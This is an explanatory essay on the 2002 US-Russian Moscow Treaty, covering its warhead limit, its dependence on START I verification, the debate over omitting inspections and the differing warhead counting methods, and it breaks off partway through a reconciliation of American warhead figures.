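# The 2002 Moscow Treaty: a warhead limit without its own verification

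## What the Moscow Treaty said and how it stood beside START I

Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, known as the Moscow Treaty, in Moscow on 24 May 2002. It committed the United States and Russia each to cut their strategic nuclear warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 31 December 2012. The treaty was in force from 1 June 2003 until 5 February 2011, when New START replaced it. It has five articles and, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance*, fewer than 500 words. It contains no inspections, data exchanges or counting rules, because the two governments could not agree on them. To check each other's reductions, they relied on START I, a much longer treaty from 1991 that was due to expire three years before the deadline for the warhead cuts. START I's negotiators had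 designed its information to check a different limit, and neither side received any more of it after START I expired in December 2009.

### Warheads, delivery vehicles and the means of watching them

A delivery vehicle is a long-range missile or heavy bomber that carries nuclear warheads. The missiles are either intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), based in silos or on mobile launchers on land, or submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). Each warhead on a missile travels in a reentry vehicle, a shell that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. The Moscow Treaty did not limit shorter-range nuclear weapons, which count as non-strategic.

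Many missiles carry several warheads, so counting missiles does not give the number of warheads. The Soviet SS-18, the largest ICBM of the period, carried ten, and the American Minuteman III carried between one and three. The number on a given missile can also change. Crews can remove some of the warheads while the missile stays in service, which is called downloading. If the removed warheads go into storage, crews can later put them back, which is called uploading.

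Each side could find and count the other's missile silos, submarines and bombers because they are large, but neither could see how many warheads a missile carried. The negotiators of START I therefore assigned each type of missile or bomber a fixed number of warheads, whatever it actually carried, and multiplied that by the number of missiles or bombers of that type. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* (2010) describes this counting rule in detail. In July 2009, Russia's 104 SS-18 missiles counted as 1,040 warheads, at ten per missile. The assigned number could differ widely from the real one. The American Trident II, a submarine missile with room for twelve warheads, was listed in the data base with eight, and a B-2 bomber with room for sixteen bombs counted as one warhead.

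Each side got most of its knowledge of the other from national technical means, its own satellites and other remote sensors. A state can use these without the other's permission, though a treaty can help by forbidding the other side to jam or hide from them. START I has such a clause, but the Moscow Treaty does not.

Monitoring is collecting information about the other side, such as a satellite picture, an inspector's report or a notice that a missile has moved. Verification is judging from that information whether the other side complies. The Congressional Research Service puts the language of the treaty at the core of verification, since an analyst has to compare the forces observed with the forces the text permits. If a rule is vague enough, a government may have an excellent picture of another's submarines and still be unable to decide whether the other has broken it. No system catches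 every violation, and the aim under START I was a high probability of detecting those large enough to matter militarily.

### START I in outline

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I on 31 July 1991, and after the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan replaced it as parties. The articles fill 36 pages in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, not counting the annexes and protocols. The treaty limited each side to 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles and 6,000 attributed warheads, of which at most 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. These limits applied seven years after entry into force, with intermediate ceilings at three and five years. The parties exchanged data on the numbers and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers, and notified each other of changes, including movements, eliminations, flight tests and new types. Inspectors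 could visit declared sites to confirm the figures, and could examine a deployed missile to confirm that it held no more reentry vehicles than its attributed number. With few exceptions, each side also had to broadcast its missile test measurements openly and hand over the recordings. A Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission met at either side's request to settle compliance questions. The treaty had a term of fifteen years, which the parties could extend by five years at a time.

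### The five articles

The Moscow Treaty fills two pages in *Moscow Treaty* (2002), a copy of the text from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation. Its only limit, in Article I, obliges each party to cut its strategic nuclear warheads to a total that "does not exceed 1700-2200" by 31 December 2012. The range, an odd form for a ceiling, comes from the presidents' earlier announcements. Bush had named 1,700 to 2,200 on 13 November 2001, and Putin 1,500 to 2,200 a month later. In practice, only the upper figure was binding. The Congressional Research Service, in *Nuclear Arms Control* (2011), reads the obligation as met if a side could show no more than 2,200 warheads on the final day.

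Article I also ties the reductions to what each president had "stated" on those dates, instead of defining a warhead. Bush had spoken of "operationally deployed" warheads, a category that excludes those in storage. Putin had not said what he meant to count, and each side was free to use its own measure.

The Moscow Treaty set no interim ceilings. Until 31 December 2012, a party could hold as many warheads as it liked within START I's limits, and could slow, stop or reverse its reductions, without breaking the treaty. The limit took effect on that date, and the treaty was due to expire the same day. A verifier could therefore judge compliance with the limit on only one day, and before then could judge at most whether a party seemed to be on course to meet it. Unless the parties extended the treaty, nothing in it would have stopped either of them from going back above 2,200 warheads on 1 January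 2013.

Under the second sentence of Article I, each party "shall determine for itself the composition and structure of its strategic offensive arms". Neither had to reduce its missiles, submarines or bombers, or destroy any warheads or the missiles that had carried them. Russia could keep its ICBMs with several warheads, which START II, a 1993 treaty that never came into force, would have banned. The negotiators chose the title to reflect the treaty's focus on warheads. In a commentary for the Senate, which appears in the Arms Control Association's *Letter of Transmittal and Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty* (2002), the Bush administration explained that "strategic offensive arms" had traditionally meant delivery vehicles and launchers, and that "strategic offensive reductions" would show that the new treaty was about warheads. The phrase had no literal Russian equivalent, so the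 Russian title refers to reductions in strategic offensive "potential". Limiting only warheads made compliance harder to check than under START I, which had limited delivery vehicles, which are visible from above, and counted an agreed number of warheads for each.

In Article II, a single sentence, the parties agree that START I "remains in force in accordance with its terms". According to the administration's commentary, the article shows that the two treaties are separate. START I's provisions "do not extend to the Moscow Treaty", and the Moscow Treaty does not change START I's status. Article II did not prolong START I, whose terms included an expiry date of 5 December 2009, or apply START I's inspections to the new limit. Later summaries are less clear about this. The Arms Control Association writes that the two countries agreed to keep START I in force, which suggests an undertaking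 to preserve it. The summary of the Congressional Research Service report combines Article II with the plan to use START I's verification regime, though the body of the report keeps them separate. An American inspector at a Russian missile base in 2005 was there under START I to confirm START I's figures, and had no right under the Moscow Treaty to ask for anything more.

Article III set up a Bilateral Implementation Commission, which was to meet at least twice a year "for purposes of implementing this Treaty". START I had expressly tasked its commission with resolving compliance questions and allowed it to agree on measures to make that treaty work better. The Moscow Treaty stated no agenda or procedure for the new commission and gave it no power to make decisions.

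Article IV deals with ratification, duration and withdrawal. The parties could extend the treaty by agreement, and the administration believed an extension would not need the Senate's consent. Article V provides for registration with the United Nations.

### Leaving on three months' notice

Either party could withdraw from the Moscow Treaty "in exercising its national sovereignty" on three months' written notice, without giving a reason. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, START I and START II all required six months' notice, and a party could withdraw only if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. START I also required the party to describe those events in its notice. The older terms gave the other side twice as much warning and a statement of reasons it could examine and dispute. Withdrawal was still possible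 under such terms, as the United States showed when it gave notice under the ABM Treaty in December 2001 and was out by 13 June 2002, three weeks after the Moscow signing.

American negotiators had wanted even looser terms. According to the Congressional Research Service, they reportedly proposed a withdrawal notice period of only 45 days and a right to exceed the limit briefly, without withdrawing, if international circumstances called for it. They did not need that right because the treaty had no interim ceilings, so a party could exceed 2,200 warheads at any time before the final day.

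In the US Senate, an amendment to require the president to consult Congress 60 days before any decision to withdraw from the treaty or extend it failed by 44 votes to 50, according to NTI's *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT)*, a chronology of the treaty. The Russian parliament's ratification law reportedly listed two situations in which Russia should consider withdrawing: a significant build-up of strategic offensive forces by another state or group of states, and the deployment of missile defences that could significantly blunt Russia's arsenal. Washington could not hold Moscow to this guidance.

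Under such a clause, a government that expected to be over the limit at the end of 2012 could have given notice by late September of that year and withdrawn before the limit took effect, without violating the treaty. The other side would have had three months' warning, possibly without an explanation.

### The Joint Declaration of 24 May 2002

The link between the Moscow Treaty and START I's verification is in a separate declaration on relations between the two countries, which Bush and Putin issued the day they signed the treaty. The *Joint Declaration by President George W. Bush and President Vladimir V. Putin* (2002), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, is long and also covers terrorism, trade, the Middle East and HIV/AIDS. Near the end, the presidents wrote that both sides proceeded on the basis that START I remained in force in accordance with its terms. They added that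 START I's provisions would be the foundation for "confidence, transparency, and predictability" as the two countries made further cuts, along with "other supplementary measures, including transparency measures, to be agreed".

The sentence commits the two sides to less than it may appear to. It does not mention verification, adds nothing to either side's existing obligations under START I, and contains no promise to keep START I's measures going beyond 2009. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Issue Statement on Strategic Cooperation* records that American officials could give no details of the supplementary measures under consideration. The two presidents also created a Consultative Group for Strategic Security, chaired by their foreign and defence ministers, as the main place to share information and plans.

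Within a month the American account had become firmer about using START I's verification regime and weaker about supplementary measures. The U.S. Senate's *The Moscow Treaty* (2002) contains both letters sent to senators with the treaty. Bush wrote that the parties "will use the comprehensive verification regime" of START I. Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote that supplementary measures "may be agreed in the future", where the declaration had them "to be agreed". Bush asked the Senate to approve the treaty, not the declaration, which stated the two presidents' intentions. A side that let the START I foundation lapse would not have violated any article of the Moscow Treaty.

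### The dates

Powell's letter also gave both expiry dates, 5 December 2009 for START I and 31 December 2012 for the Moscow Treaty, so the Senate could see from the start that START I was due to expire first.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 July 1991 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign START I |
| 3 January 1993 | The United States and Russia sign START II, which never enters into force |
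| December 1994 | START I enters into force for fifteen years |
| 13 November 2001 | Bush announces a cut to 1,700–2,200 operationally deployed warheads |
| 13 December 2001 | Putin proposes 1,500–2,200 warheads for each side |
| 24 May 2002 | Bush and Putin sign the Moscow Treaty and issue the Joint Declaration |
| 13–14 June 2002 | The United States leaves the ABM Treaty; Russia renounces START II the next day |
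| 6 March 2003 | The US Senate approves the Moscow Treaty, 95–0 |
| 14 May 2003 | The Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, approves it, 294–134 |
| 1 June 2003 | The Moscow Treaty enters into force |
| **5 December 2009** | **START I expires, and its data exchange and inspections end** |
| 8 April 2010 | The United States and Russia sign New START |
| 5 February 2011 | New START enters into force and supersedes the Moscow Treaty |
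| **31 December 2012** | **Original due date of the warhead limit, and original expiry of the Moscow Treaty** |

START I was due to expire three years and 26 days before the Moscow Treaty's warhead limit had to be met. A single five-year extension of START I would have covered that gap with almost two years to spare. In the end, the Moscow Treaty was in force without START I for only fourteen months, from December 2009 to February 2011, when New START took over. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) treats New START as the replacement for both treaties. The Moscow Treaty lapsed almost two years before its limit was due on the last day of 2012, so neither side ever had to show under that treaty that it had met the limit.

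## Deciding whether to include inspections, 2001–2003

The Moscow Treaty might have included its own inspections. In early 2002 both governments said they wanted some way to check the new limit, and American officials described several. The negotiators dropped the subject before the presidents met in Moscow, and in July three senior American officials each gave senators a different explanation.

### From a handshake to a treaty

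When Bush announced the American cuts on 13 November 2001, at a summit with Putin in Washington, he said that the two countries did not need "endless hours of arms control discussions". He was willing to "write it down on a piece of paper", but thought a handshake was enough. Putin said he appreciated the decision and asked for "a reliable and verifiable agreement". The Americans had taken their number from a Pentagon review of what the United States needed, and they did not bargain over it. In the hearings on the treaty, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reduction* (2002), Powell summarized what Bush had told Putin: "We are going there unilaterally. Come with us or not."

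When talks opened in January 2002, American officials had moved on to proposing an exchange of letters stating each government's intentions, perhaps with a joint declaration promising more openness about forces. Neither document would have been legally binding. Russian negotiators wanted a treaty modeled on START I, with a lower ceiling and the same kinds of counting rules, elimination rules and verification procedures. According to the Congressional Research Service, they had two main reasons. Economic pressure was going to shrink Russia's forces whatever it signed, and a treaty would commit the United States to reductions too, under Bush and later presidents. A treaty would also show that Russia was still an equal partner in arms control, though no longer an equal in military or economic strength.

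The prospects looked poor at the time. In *The End of Strategic Arms Control?*, a memo for PONARS, a research programme on Russian security, Podvig (2002) remarked that the two governments claimed they were no longer adversaries but were solving very few of the problems of nuclear arms control.

Officials in Washington were divided. The Pentagon's leaders argued strongly against any binding limit on offensive weapons because they wanted to be free to raise or lower American forces as circumstances changed. Douglas Feith, an undersecretary of defense, told senators in February that he saw no reason to "dictate the size and composition of Russia's strategic forces by legal means". If there had to be a binding text, some in the Pentagon wanted it to cover only the procedures for verifying how many warheads each side had deployed. Such an agreement would have made verification binding but left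 each side free to abandon its reductions, the reverse of the Moscow Treaty.

Powell favoured a binding agreement because he thought it would help Putin against domestic critics of his policy towards the United States. In early February he told the Foreign Relations Committee that the result would be legally binding. It could be an executive agreement, which would need a majority in both houses of Congress, or a treaty, which would need two-thirds of the Senate. Bush accepted the idea in March, saying that there had to be "a document that outlives both of us". Like the Pentagon, he also stressed verification, calling it "the most important thing".

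In the same month Senators Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms, the committee's leading Democrat and Republican, wrote to the White House, reportedly demanding that Bush submit any agreement as a treaty. They argued that obligations of this size required the Senate's consent. On 13 May Bush announced a treaty, and one official said the senators had helped bring about the change. By then the legal form mattered less to the administration, because the Russians had accepted a text that left American plans untouched.

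### The measures they discussed

US officials wanted to limit the warheads actually on missiles and at bomber bases while leaving most of the missiles and bombers in service. They recognised that counting this way would make it hard for each side to monitor what the other had deployed, so they proposed ways to check. At a Pentagon briefing on 16 January 2002 they spoke of "more detailed exchanges of information, visits to particular sites, additional kinds of inspections".

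According to the Congressional Research Service, each side could have declared how many warheads it kept on each type of missile, and inspectors could have checked some missiles to confirm that none held more. The declarations would have given a ceiling for the whole force. Under the Moscow Treaty, for example, the service expected the United States to count 288 submarine missiles carrying up to 1,152 warheads, or four each. If the US Navy had declared four per missile and inspectors had never found more, Russia would have had good reason to believe that those missiles carried no more than 1,152 warheads in total. A more intrusive procedure would have let inspectors count the warheads on each missile they visited. This is useful when missiles of the same type carry different numbers of warheads, as the United States planned for the Minuteman III.

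Inspectors could also have counted the warheads in storage sites. Under the American interpretation, stored warheads did not count against the limit, but Russia's main worry was that the United States could put them back on missiles and bombers. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Russian Nuclear Arms Control Agenda After SORT*, Russian officials feared that it could return as many as 2,400 this way, for a total of 4,600, more than three times the 1,500 that Russia planned to deploy. Yet the Russian armed forces and the Ministry of Atomic Energy had long resisted opening their own warhead production and storage sites, or even exchanging information about them. In February 2000, during consultations on a further treaty that never came about, Russia had flatly rejected an American proposal for a comprehensive data exchange.

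The two sides agreed in principle that the new agreement needed a verification regime, which could draw on START I's and add new measures for warheads. Russian officials wanted a formal system of inspections and data exchanges, while the Americans preferred to promise cooperation in general terms, without specifying the number, type or location of inspections. The negotiators never settled which of START I's measures to use or which new ones to add.

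In early May Russia apparently gave up its demand for START I's counting rules, leaving each side free to decide which of its warheads the treaty limited. Inspectors have to compare what they find with a declared number of some agreed kind of object, and the parties no longer agreed on what to count. Powell acknowledged this connection in a written answer to the committee. He wrote that once both countries had agreed that each could reduce in its own way, it appeared to the Americans that "there was no immediate need to work out transparency measures", and Russia agreed to leave them out. The presidents signed the treaty later that month with an understanding that discussions on transparency would continue, but these did not take place until 2006, when the two governments began to consider what should replace START I.

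Accounts differ on how far Russia pressed for the destruction of warheads, which would have needed its own verification. Powell wrote that Russian negotiators had proposed no measures for dismantling warheads. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia first failed to get the delivery vehicles eliminated, then proposed eliminating the warheads withdrawn from deployment, but made no specific suggestion for verifying this.

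### What senators heard in July 2002

Powell appeared before the committee on 9 July. He said in his prepared statement that the treaty had no verification provisions of its own because American security and the new relationship with Russia "do not require such provisions". Past verification regimes, he said, were the product of two countries "suspicious and distrustful of one another". The administration "did not seek any new verification measures" when negotiating this treaty. Section 306 of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Act required him to report whether the treaty was verifiable. He had reported that it was "not constructed to be verifiable", and he told the senators that "it is indeed not".

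Under questioning, Powell was less consistent. He told Biden that on 31 December 2012 Russia "will demonstrate to us on that day" that it had no more than the permitted number of warheads. He said that someone who went to its missile fields, submarines and bombers would see this. The treaty's five articles do not require either party to demonstrate anything or to let anyone in. When Senator John Kerry asked whether there was anything in the treaty "that gets to the warheads in verification", Powell answered "No".

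Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld and General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified on 17 July. Six days later, Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, contrasted their statements. *Prepared Testimony of Christopher E. Paine* quotes Rumsfeld as seeing "no need" for detailed verification procedures, because "there simply isn't any way on Earth to verify what Russia is doing" with its warheads. It quotes Myers as telling the committee that "we pushed hard on a verification regime" and that "it just never materialized".

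The three explanations cannot all be right as they stand. Powell's claim that the administration sought no new measures is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon briefing in January or Bush's remark in March. It also seems to conflict with his own written answer, in which he recalled that the two sides "exchanged views on a moderate set of potential reciprocal transparency measures" early in the talks. Powell's two statements are compatible only if transparency and verification are different. Paine thought the administration was exploiting that distinction, and he called its idea of transparency an "informal, anemic substitute" for mandatory, reciprocal verification.

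Rumsfeld's argument has some force for a country's whole stock of warheads, many of which sit in closed storage sites. But the American commitment covered only warheads on missiles and weapons at bomber bases, and START I inspectors were already checking the warheads on missiles. The committee asked Powell in writing whether inspectors could confirm that a missile held fewer warheads than START I attributed to it. He replied that this was "technically feasible", though START I did not require anyone to allow it.

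Myers's account is closer to what happened in the early months, when American officials proposed measures that were not adopted. But "pushed hard" suggests that Russia refused, whereas the Congressional Research Service reports that the Russians wanted the more formal system. Powell's written answer fits the negotiating history best, though it leaves out the disagreement over how formal the measures should be. The two sides discussed measures at first, then agreed to drop them once the limit had become loose enough for each side to interpret on its own. Paine urged the committee to obtain the negotiating record and check for itself.

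### The case for leaving inspections out

Each side was going to cut its forces with or without a treaty. The Pentagon had settled on 1,700 to 2,200 warheads before the talks began. Powell told the committee that if Russia had chosen to stay at 6,000, Bush would have replied, "fine, I am safe with 1,700 to 2,200". Russia could not afford to keep what it had. Biden put its defence budget at about $7.5 billion a year, against some $390 billion for the United States. Inspections are worth doing when the results might change what a government does. The results would have changed very little if the United States was going to make the same reductions whatever inspectors found and Russia's missiles were wearing out regardless.

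Some evidence also suggested that the two militaries had stopped assuming the worst of each other. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States briefly raised the alert level of its strategic forces. During the Cold War, Moscow would probably have responded by doing the same. Instead, according to Powell, the Russians suspended major parts of a strategic exercise. They later agreed to pause some START I inspections at American bases on heightened alert.

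Leaving out inspections saved time; the talks took about four months. The American arms-control specialist Gottemoeller (2003) judged that neither country was willing to take on another 500-page treaty like START I. Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican who had worked for a decade on disarmament in Russia, said that an agreement meant to meet every challenge "would surely have been crushed under its weight". Leaving out inspections also saved money. Short-notice inspections are the most expensive part of verification and the hardest to organise, and Russia had reportedly wanted fewer of them since the 1990s.

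Lugar also cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as a reason not to expect too much of detailed treaties. The convention has elaborate verification procedures and gave its parties ten years to destroy their stocks. He told the committee that more than five years after the United States and Russia had ratified it, Russia had destroyed four or five pounds out of 40,000 metric tons. Inspectors could not provide the money and working destruction plants that Russia needed.

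American planners also wanted to be free to change their plans. Unlike Russia, the United States was no longer making new warheads, so the administration wanted to keep many of those it removed in case a fault appeared in a deployed type or a new threat arose. A detailed verification regime might have required it to declare and explain each movement of these warheads. John Bolton, a principal American negotiator of the treaty, was still citing it as a model sixteen years later. Defense One's *John Bolton Keeps Citing This 2002 Pact as an Arms-Control Model* (2018) rejects the comparison, arguing that the treaty was ill-defined and unverifiable and that Russia would not sign such a text again.

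### What the critics answered

Senators questioned the American plan to keep warheads in reserve. Powell expected the United States to keep roughly 4,600 strategic warheads, both deployed and stored. Biden asked why, if the Cold War was over, the country needed thousands of warheads that it could reload. Powell answered that Russia would have nuclear weapons for many years and that nobody could predict the future. He had defended the numbers to Kerry on similar grounds earlier in the hearing, and Kerry had replied that keeping the weapons as a hedge was an argument for verification. A government that keeps a hedge because relations may worsen has the same reason to monitor the other side. Powell told Kerry that START I would provide "a great deal of verification" for the first seven years. A later administration would have to deal with the three years after START I expired.

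Paine argued that the administration was generalising from the views of one president. Bush might not care how many warheads Russia had, but "a future President might not be comfortable with that". Paine doubted that a president of either party could withstand the political pressure if Russia pulled well ahead. He pointed out that Rumsfeld himself had spoken of a country that might "try to sprint toward parity or superiority", which is hard to reconcile with not caring how many warheads Russia had.

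Paine also questioned whether the treaty created an obligation at all. He considered an agreement binding only if an impartial authority could identify its terms and rule on them. He thought the Moscow Treaty failed this test because it did not define warheads and its limit applied only on its last day, and he dismissed it as "a mere 'memorandum of conversation' masquerading as a treaty." He noted that the United States did not count the warheads of submarines in overhaul. Just before the deadline, a party could therefore declare enough of its force to be in overhaul to bring the total under 2,200, then return that force to service days later. Paine did not expect either side to do this soon, but he found no safeguard against it in the text.

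He also reminded the senators of a condition, proposed by Biden, that the Senate had adopted when it approved START I in 1992. It required the president, in connection with any further agreement reducing strategic arms, to seek an arrangement for monitoring the number of nuclear weapons in each country's stockpile, by means including reciprocal inspections and data exchanges. Paine could not tell from the testimony whether the administration had sought such an arrangement. Taken literally, Powell's statement that it had sought no new verification measures would mean that it had not.

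The lack of information also affected Russia. Biden warned that a weakened Russia, unable to see what the United States was doing, could fear an attack and keep its remaining missiles ready to launch. In *The Agenda for Arms Control Negotiations After the Moscow Treaty*, another PONARS memo, Sokov (2002) accepted that neither side still feared a massive surprise attack or needed a complicated treaty. But he argued that deterrence depends on perceptions, and that almost any crisis, such as one over Iraq or Georgia, could revive old suspicions. Many Russian officers and civilian experts already worried that the United States could secretly and quickly double its deployed warheads. If each side had enough reliable information about the other, Sokov argued, changes in its forces would not come as a surprise, and misperception would be less likely to cause a crisis.

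Sokov therefore considered the lack of transparency provisions the treaty's greatest drawback and thought START I "of little help" in making up for it. He explained the omission much as Powell had in his written answer, but drew the opposite conclusion. According to Sokov, the negotiators had removed the detailed limits, so nothing left seemed to require a robust verification system, and they overlooked the need for predictability. He saw good relations as a reason to negotiate verification while both sides could take several years over it, beginning with simple exchanges of data.

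The Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which Lugar had helped to create, gave the United States a partial substitute for inspections. The United States paid for dismantling weapons in Russia and learned a great deal about Russian forces in the process. Russia's military had long resented having no similar access to American forces. The Arms Control Association reports that Lugar, by then the committee's chairman, cited the programme's benefits for transparency as one reason for blocking Democratic efforts to add verification measures.

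Few of the critics wanted to defeat the treaty. Biden told Powell that it might have only marginal value but that he supported ratifying it. Paine feared that the administration would use a rejection as an excuse to drop other work on controlling Russian warheads, so he asked the committee to attach binding conditions instead. In February 2003 the committee approved the treaty by 19 votes to none, with conditions that required annual reports from the president but no inspections. Lugar and Biden opposed any amendment on the Senate floor, and all the proposed amendments failed.

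The administration's case was sound as long as its assumptions held. Bush had chosen his number without regard to Russia's, and relations were good in 2002. But the treaty was to run until the end of 2012, under at least one later president, and if the assumptions failed, the administration could offer only the hope of future talks.

### The unverified pledges of 1991–92

The two countries had relied on informal pledges before. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would give up most of its tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range arms meant for use on the battlefield or at sea. Gorbachev answered with similar pledges, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, confirmed and extended them in January 1992. Both sides said they would store or destroy their tactical warheads, except for some of those for aircraft. These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were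 parallel statements with no legal force, and they included no data exchange or inspections.

They produced large reductions quickly. Powell wrote to the committee that thousands of Soviet weapons, many of them in republics other than Russia, went into central storage in Russia or came off ships and submarines. A formal negotiation would have delayed this while the Soviet Union was falling apart. He added that NATO had reduced its non-strategic nuclear forces by about 85 per cent since 1991. The Arms Control Association article, which dates from shortly before the Duma voted on the Moscow Treaty, estimates that Russia's tactical arsenal had shrunk from almost 22,000 warheads to nearly 8,000 in a decade. It also reports that Russia had eliminated all its warheads for land-based tactical missiles.

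Outsiders could not establish whether Russia had kept its pledges in full. Russian officials claimed to have eliminated most of the weapons concerned and planned to finish by 2004 if they had the money. The United States judged in 2002 that Moscow had fulfilled many of its pledges but that "some concerns" remained. Biden put the number of tactical weapons still deployed at anywhere from a few thousand to 10,000, and the administration would give its own estimate only in a classified answer. Russia had stored much of its navy's tactical arsenal instead of destroying it, so it could have returned the weapons to ships quickly and cheaply.

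Reports that Russia had moved tactical warheads to Kaliningrad, its exclave between Poland and Lithuania, caused alarm in early 2001, or in January 2002 by Sokov's dating. Sokov traced the episode to a single newspaper article. He argued that if the two governments had set up a transparency regime for tactical weapons in 1991, they could have used it to resolve the concern. In a tenser period, the same article could have caused a major crisis.

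Powell still thought that the first President Bush had been right to act without a formal agreement. Biden recalled that opponents of arms control had used the lack of one to accuse Russia of breaking its word, and he assumed that the 2002 reductions were put in a treaty partly to avoid a repeat. The earlier pledges had taken weapons out of service quickly, as Powell maintained, but had left the United States unable to tell how many remained. The Moscow Treaty was legally binding, unlike those pledges, but it gave neither side any new information about the other's warheads.

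In its resolution approving the treaty, the Senate recognised that the United States had had difficulty "ascertaining with confidence" how many non-strategic weapons Russia had, and urged the president to seek cooperative measures to account for them. Powell had told senators he would take up the subject in the new Consultative Group for Strategic Security. According to the Congressional Research Service, those discussions never took place.

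## Deciding which warheads count

A verifier has to know which warheads the limit covers to judge whether a country has kept to 2,200. American negotiators wanted to count the warheads ready for use. Russian negotiators wanted to count a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile or bomber, as in START I. They agreed on one ceiling but on neither method. In mid-2009, American forces came to 5,916 warheads under START I's rules and 2,126 by the American count.

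### Two statements in place of a definition

Article I relies on the presidents' statements of late 2001, so any definition has to come from them. Bush had not explained what he meant by "operationally deployed". Putin's statements, which the Bush administration quoted in its commentary for the Senate, are vaguer still. On 13 November he proposed reducing strategic offensive arms "at the least, by a factor of three", without giving the starting total. A month later he called for "drastic, irreversible, and verifiable" reductions to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads. He may have been thinking of the warheads attributed under START I, since a third of that treaty's ceiling of 6,000 is 2,000, but neither statement confirms it.

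In *A New Way of Doing Business*, his prepared testimony of 9 July, Powell (2002) told senators that American negotiators had proposed a detailed definition of operationally deployed warheads, "but we did not achieve it". He presented the result as flexibility. Russia could use something like START I's counting, adopt the American method or choose another. Powell assured the committee that either of the first two would limit the warheads available for immediate use, but he gave no such assurance about any other method Russia might choose.

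The Congressional Research Service did not expect this ambiguity to cause compliance disputes before the deadline, since the treaty set no interim limits. On the last day, however, it could have determined whether a country had complied. Suppose a country had 300 missiles that could each carry ten warheads, and had loaded six on each. It would have 1,800 warheads by the American method and 3,000 by a rule that counted capacity. Article I gives a verifier no basis for choosing between these totals, and it does not stop a government from changing its counting method before the deadline.

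### What the United States counted

Under the definition Powell gave the Senate, the United States counted nuclear warheads in three places:

- on ICBMs in their launchers;
- on SLBMs in their launchers aboard submarines;
- on heavy bombers, or in the weapons storage areas of heavy bomber bases.

The definition left out a "small number" of spare warheads at the bomber bases, some of them for ICBMs. Powell did not give the number, and the definition set no maximum.

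Later that month, General Myers listed further exclusions in *Top U.S. Military Official Highlights Moscow Treaty Benefits* (Myers, 2002). He said the United States would not count warheads associated with systems out of operation for maintenance, including submarines in overhaul. It would also exclude warheads removed from missiles and those "nominally associated" with the Peacekeeper, a large ICBM that it was retiring. Under START I, he explained, a "notional" warhead could remain in the count after the real one was gone.

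The table compares the two methods.

| Item | START I | American count under the Moscow Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Missile with some warheads removed | Attributed number | Warheads actually on it |
| Empty silo left standing | Attributed number | None |
| Submarine in overhaul | Attributed number for every launch tube | None |
| Submarine converted to carry conventional cruise missiles, launch tubes still in place | Attributed number for every launch tube | None |
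| B-52 bomber equipped for nuclear cruise missiles | 10 | Weapons loaded or stored at its base, except spares |
| B-2 bomber | 1 | Weapons loaded or stored at its base, except spares |
| B-1 bomber, no longer equipped for nuclear missions | 1 | None |

The American method counted bomber weapons instead of aircraft. The United States assigned many of its bombers to conventional units from day to day, and the administration did not count every nuclear weapon that its bombers could carry. According to *New START Treaty* (2010), a fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, the United States had 206 nuclear-capable bombers but declared only 60 of them for nuclear missions. An air force can reassign the others, and the group considered such changes difficult or impossible to verify without intrusive measures.

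The United States also treated stored weapons unevenly. It counted bombs in bunkers at bomber bases, except for spares, but not missile warheads in bunkers at submarine bases. Kristensen (2009), who tracked nuclear forces for a research organisation, the Federation of American Scientists, estimated in *United States Reaches Moscow Treaty Warhead Limit Early* that the American rule left out hundreds of warheads stored at the navy's two missile submarine bases and the air force's three ICBM bases. The air force could lower the American total by flying bombs from a bomber base to storage elsewhere, and it moved some B83 bombs into storage to prepare to meet the limit.

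Powell defended the method as a more accurate measure of the weapons available for use "immediately or within days". It was more accurate in that respect, since START I counted hundreds of nuclear warheads on submarines that carried only conventional missiles. But a foreign government could not reproduce the American total without knowing how many warheads each missile carried, what weapons were in the bunkers at each bomber base and which of those weapons the Americans regarded as spares.

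### Russia's count

Russia appears never to have published its own definition. During the talks, its negotiators suggested that they expected to reduce warheads by eliminating or converting missiles, launchers and bombers, much as under START I, but did not commit to this. Eight years later, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Russia still rejected the American interpretation and had provided no count under the Moscow Treaty because the parties had not agreed on what to count.

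Outside analysts made their own estimates by applying the American method to Russian forces. Kristensen estimated in February 2009 that Russia had about 2,700 operational strategic warheads. A year later, the Union of Concerned Scientists estimated 2,504, compared with 3,897 under START I's rules. Both estimates were above the treaty's limit of 2,200, which had not yet taken effect. They depended on assumptions about how many warheads each Russian missile carried and which submarines were operational, and they used a definition that Russia did not accept.

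A Russian government brochure on disarmament comes closest to an official count. It charts Russia's strategic warheads between 1991 and 2017 and calls the figures the "actual quantity of nuclear weapons". The Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Nuclear Weapons Account Falls Short* identifies them as the attributed-warhead totals Russia had reported under START I. For 2012, the brochure lists more strategic warheads than Russia's missiles could carry. A verifier comparing the brochure with the American figures would have been comparing attributed warheads with loaded ones.

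### From 5,916 warheads to 2,126

The two American figures for 2009 describe almost the same force but differ by 3,790 warheads. The START I total is from July. The lower figure is for May and comes from a State Department fact sheet, as reported in *State Department Confirms FAS Warhead Estimate* (Kristensen, 2009). Neither government published a reconciliation of the two totals, so the arithmetic below is based on published data.

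The Congressional Research Service breaks down the July total into 1,600 warheads for 550 ICBM launchers, 3,264 for 432 submarine launch tubes and 1,052 for 206 bombers. Three groups of these launchers and bombers no longer had a nuclear role, so all the warheads attributed to them can be subtracted from the total.

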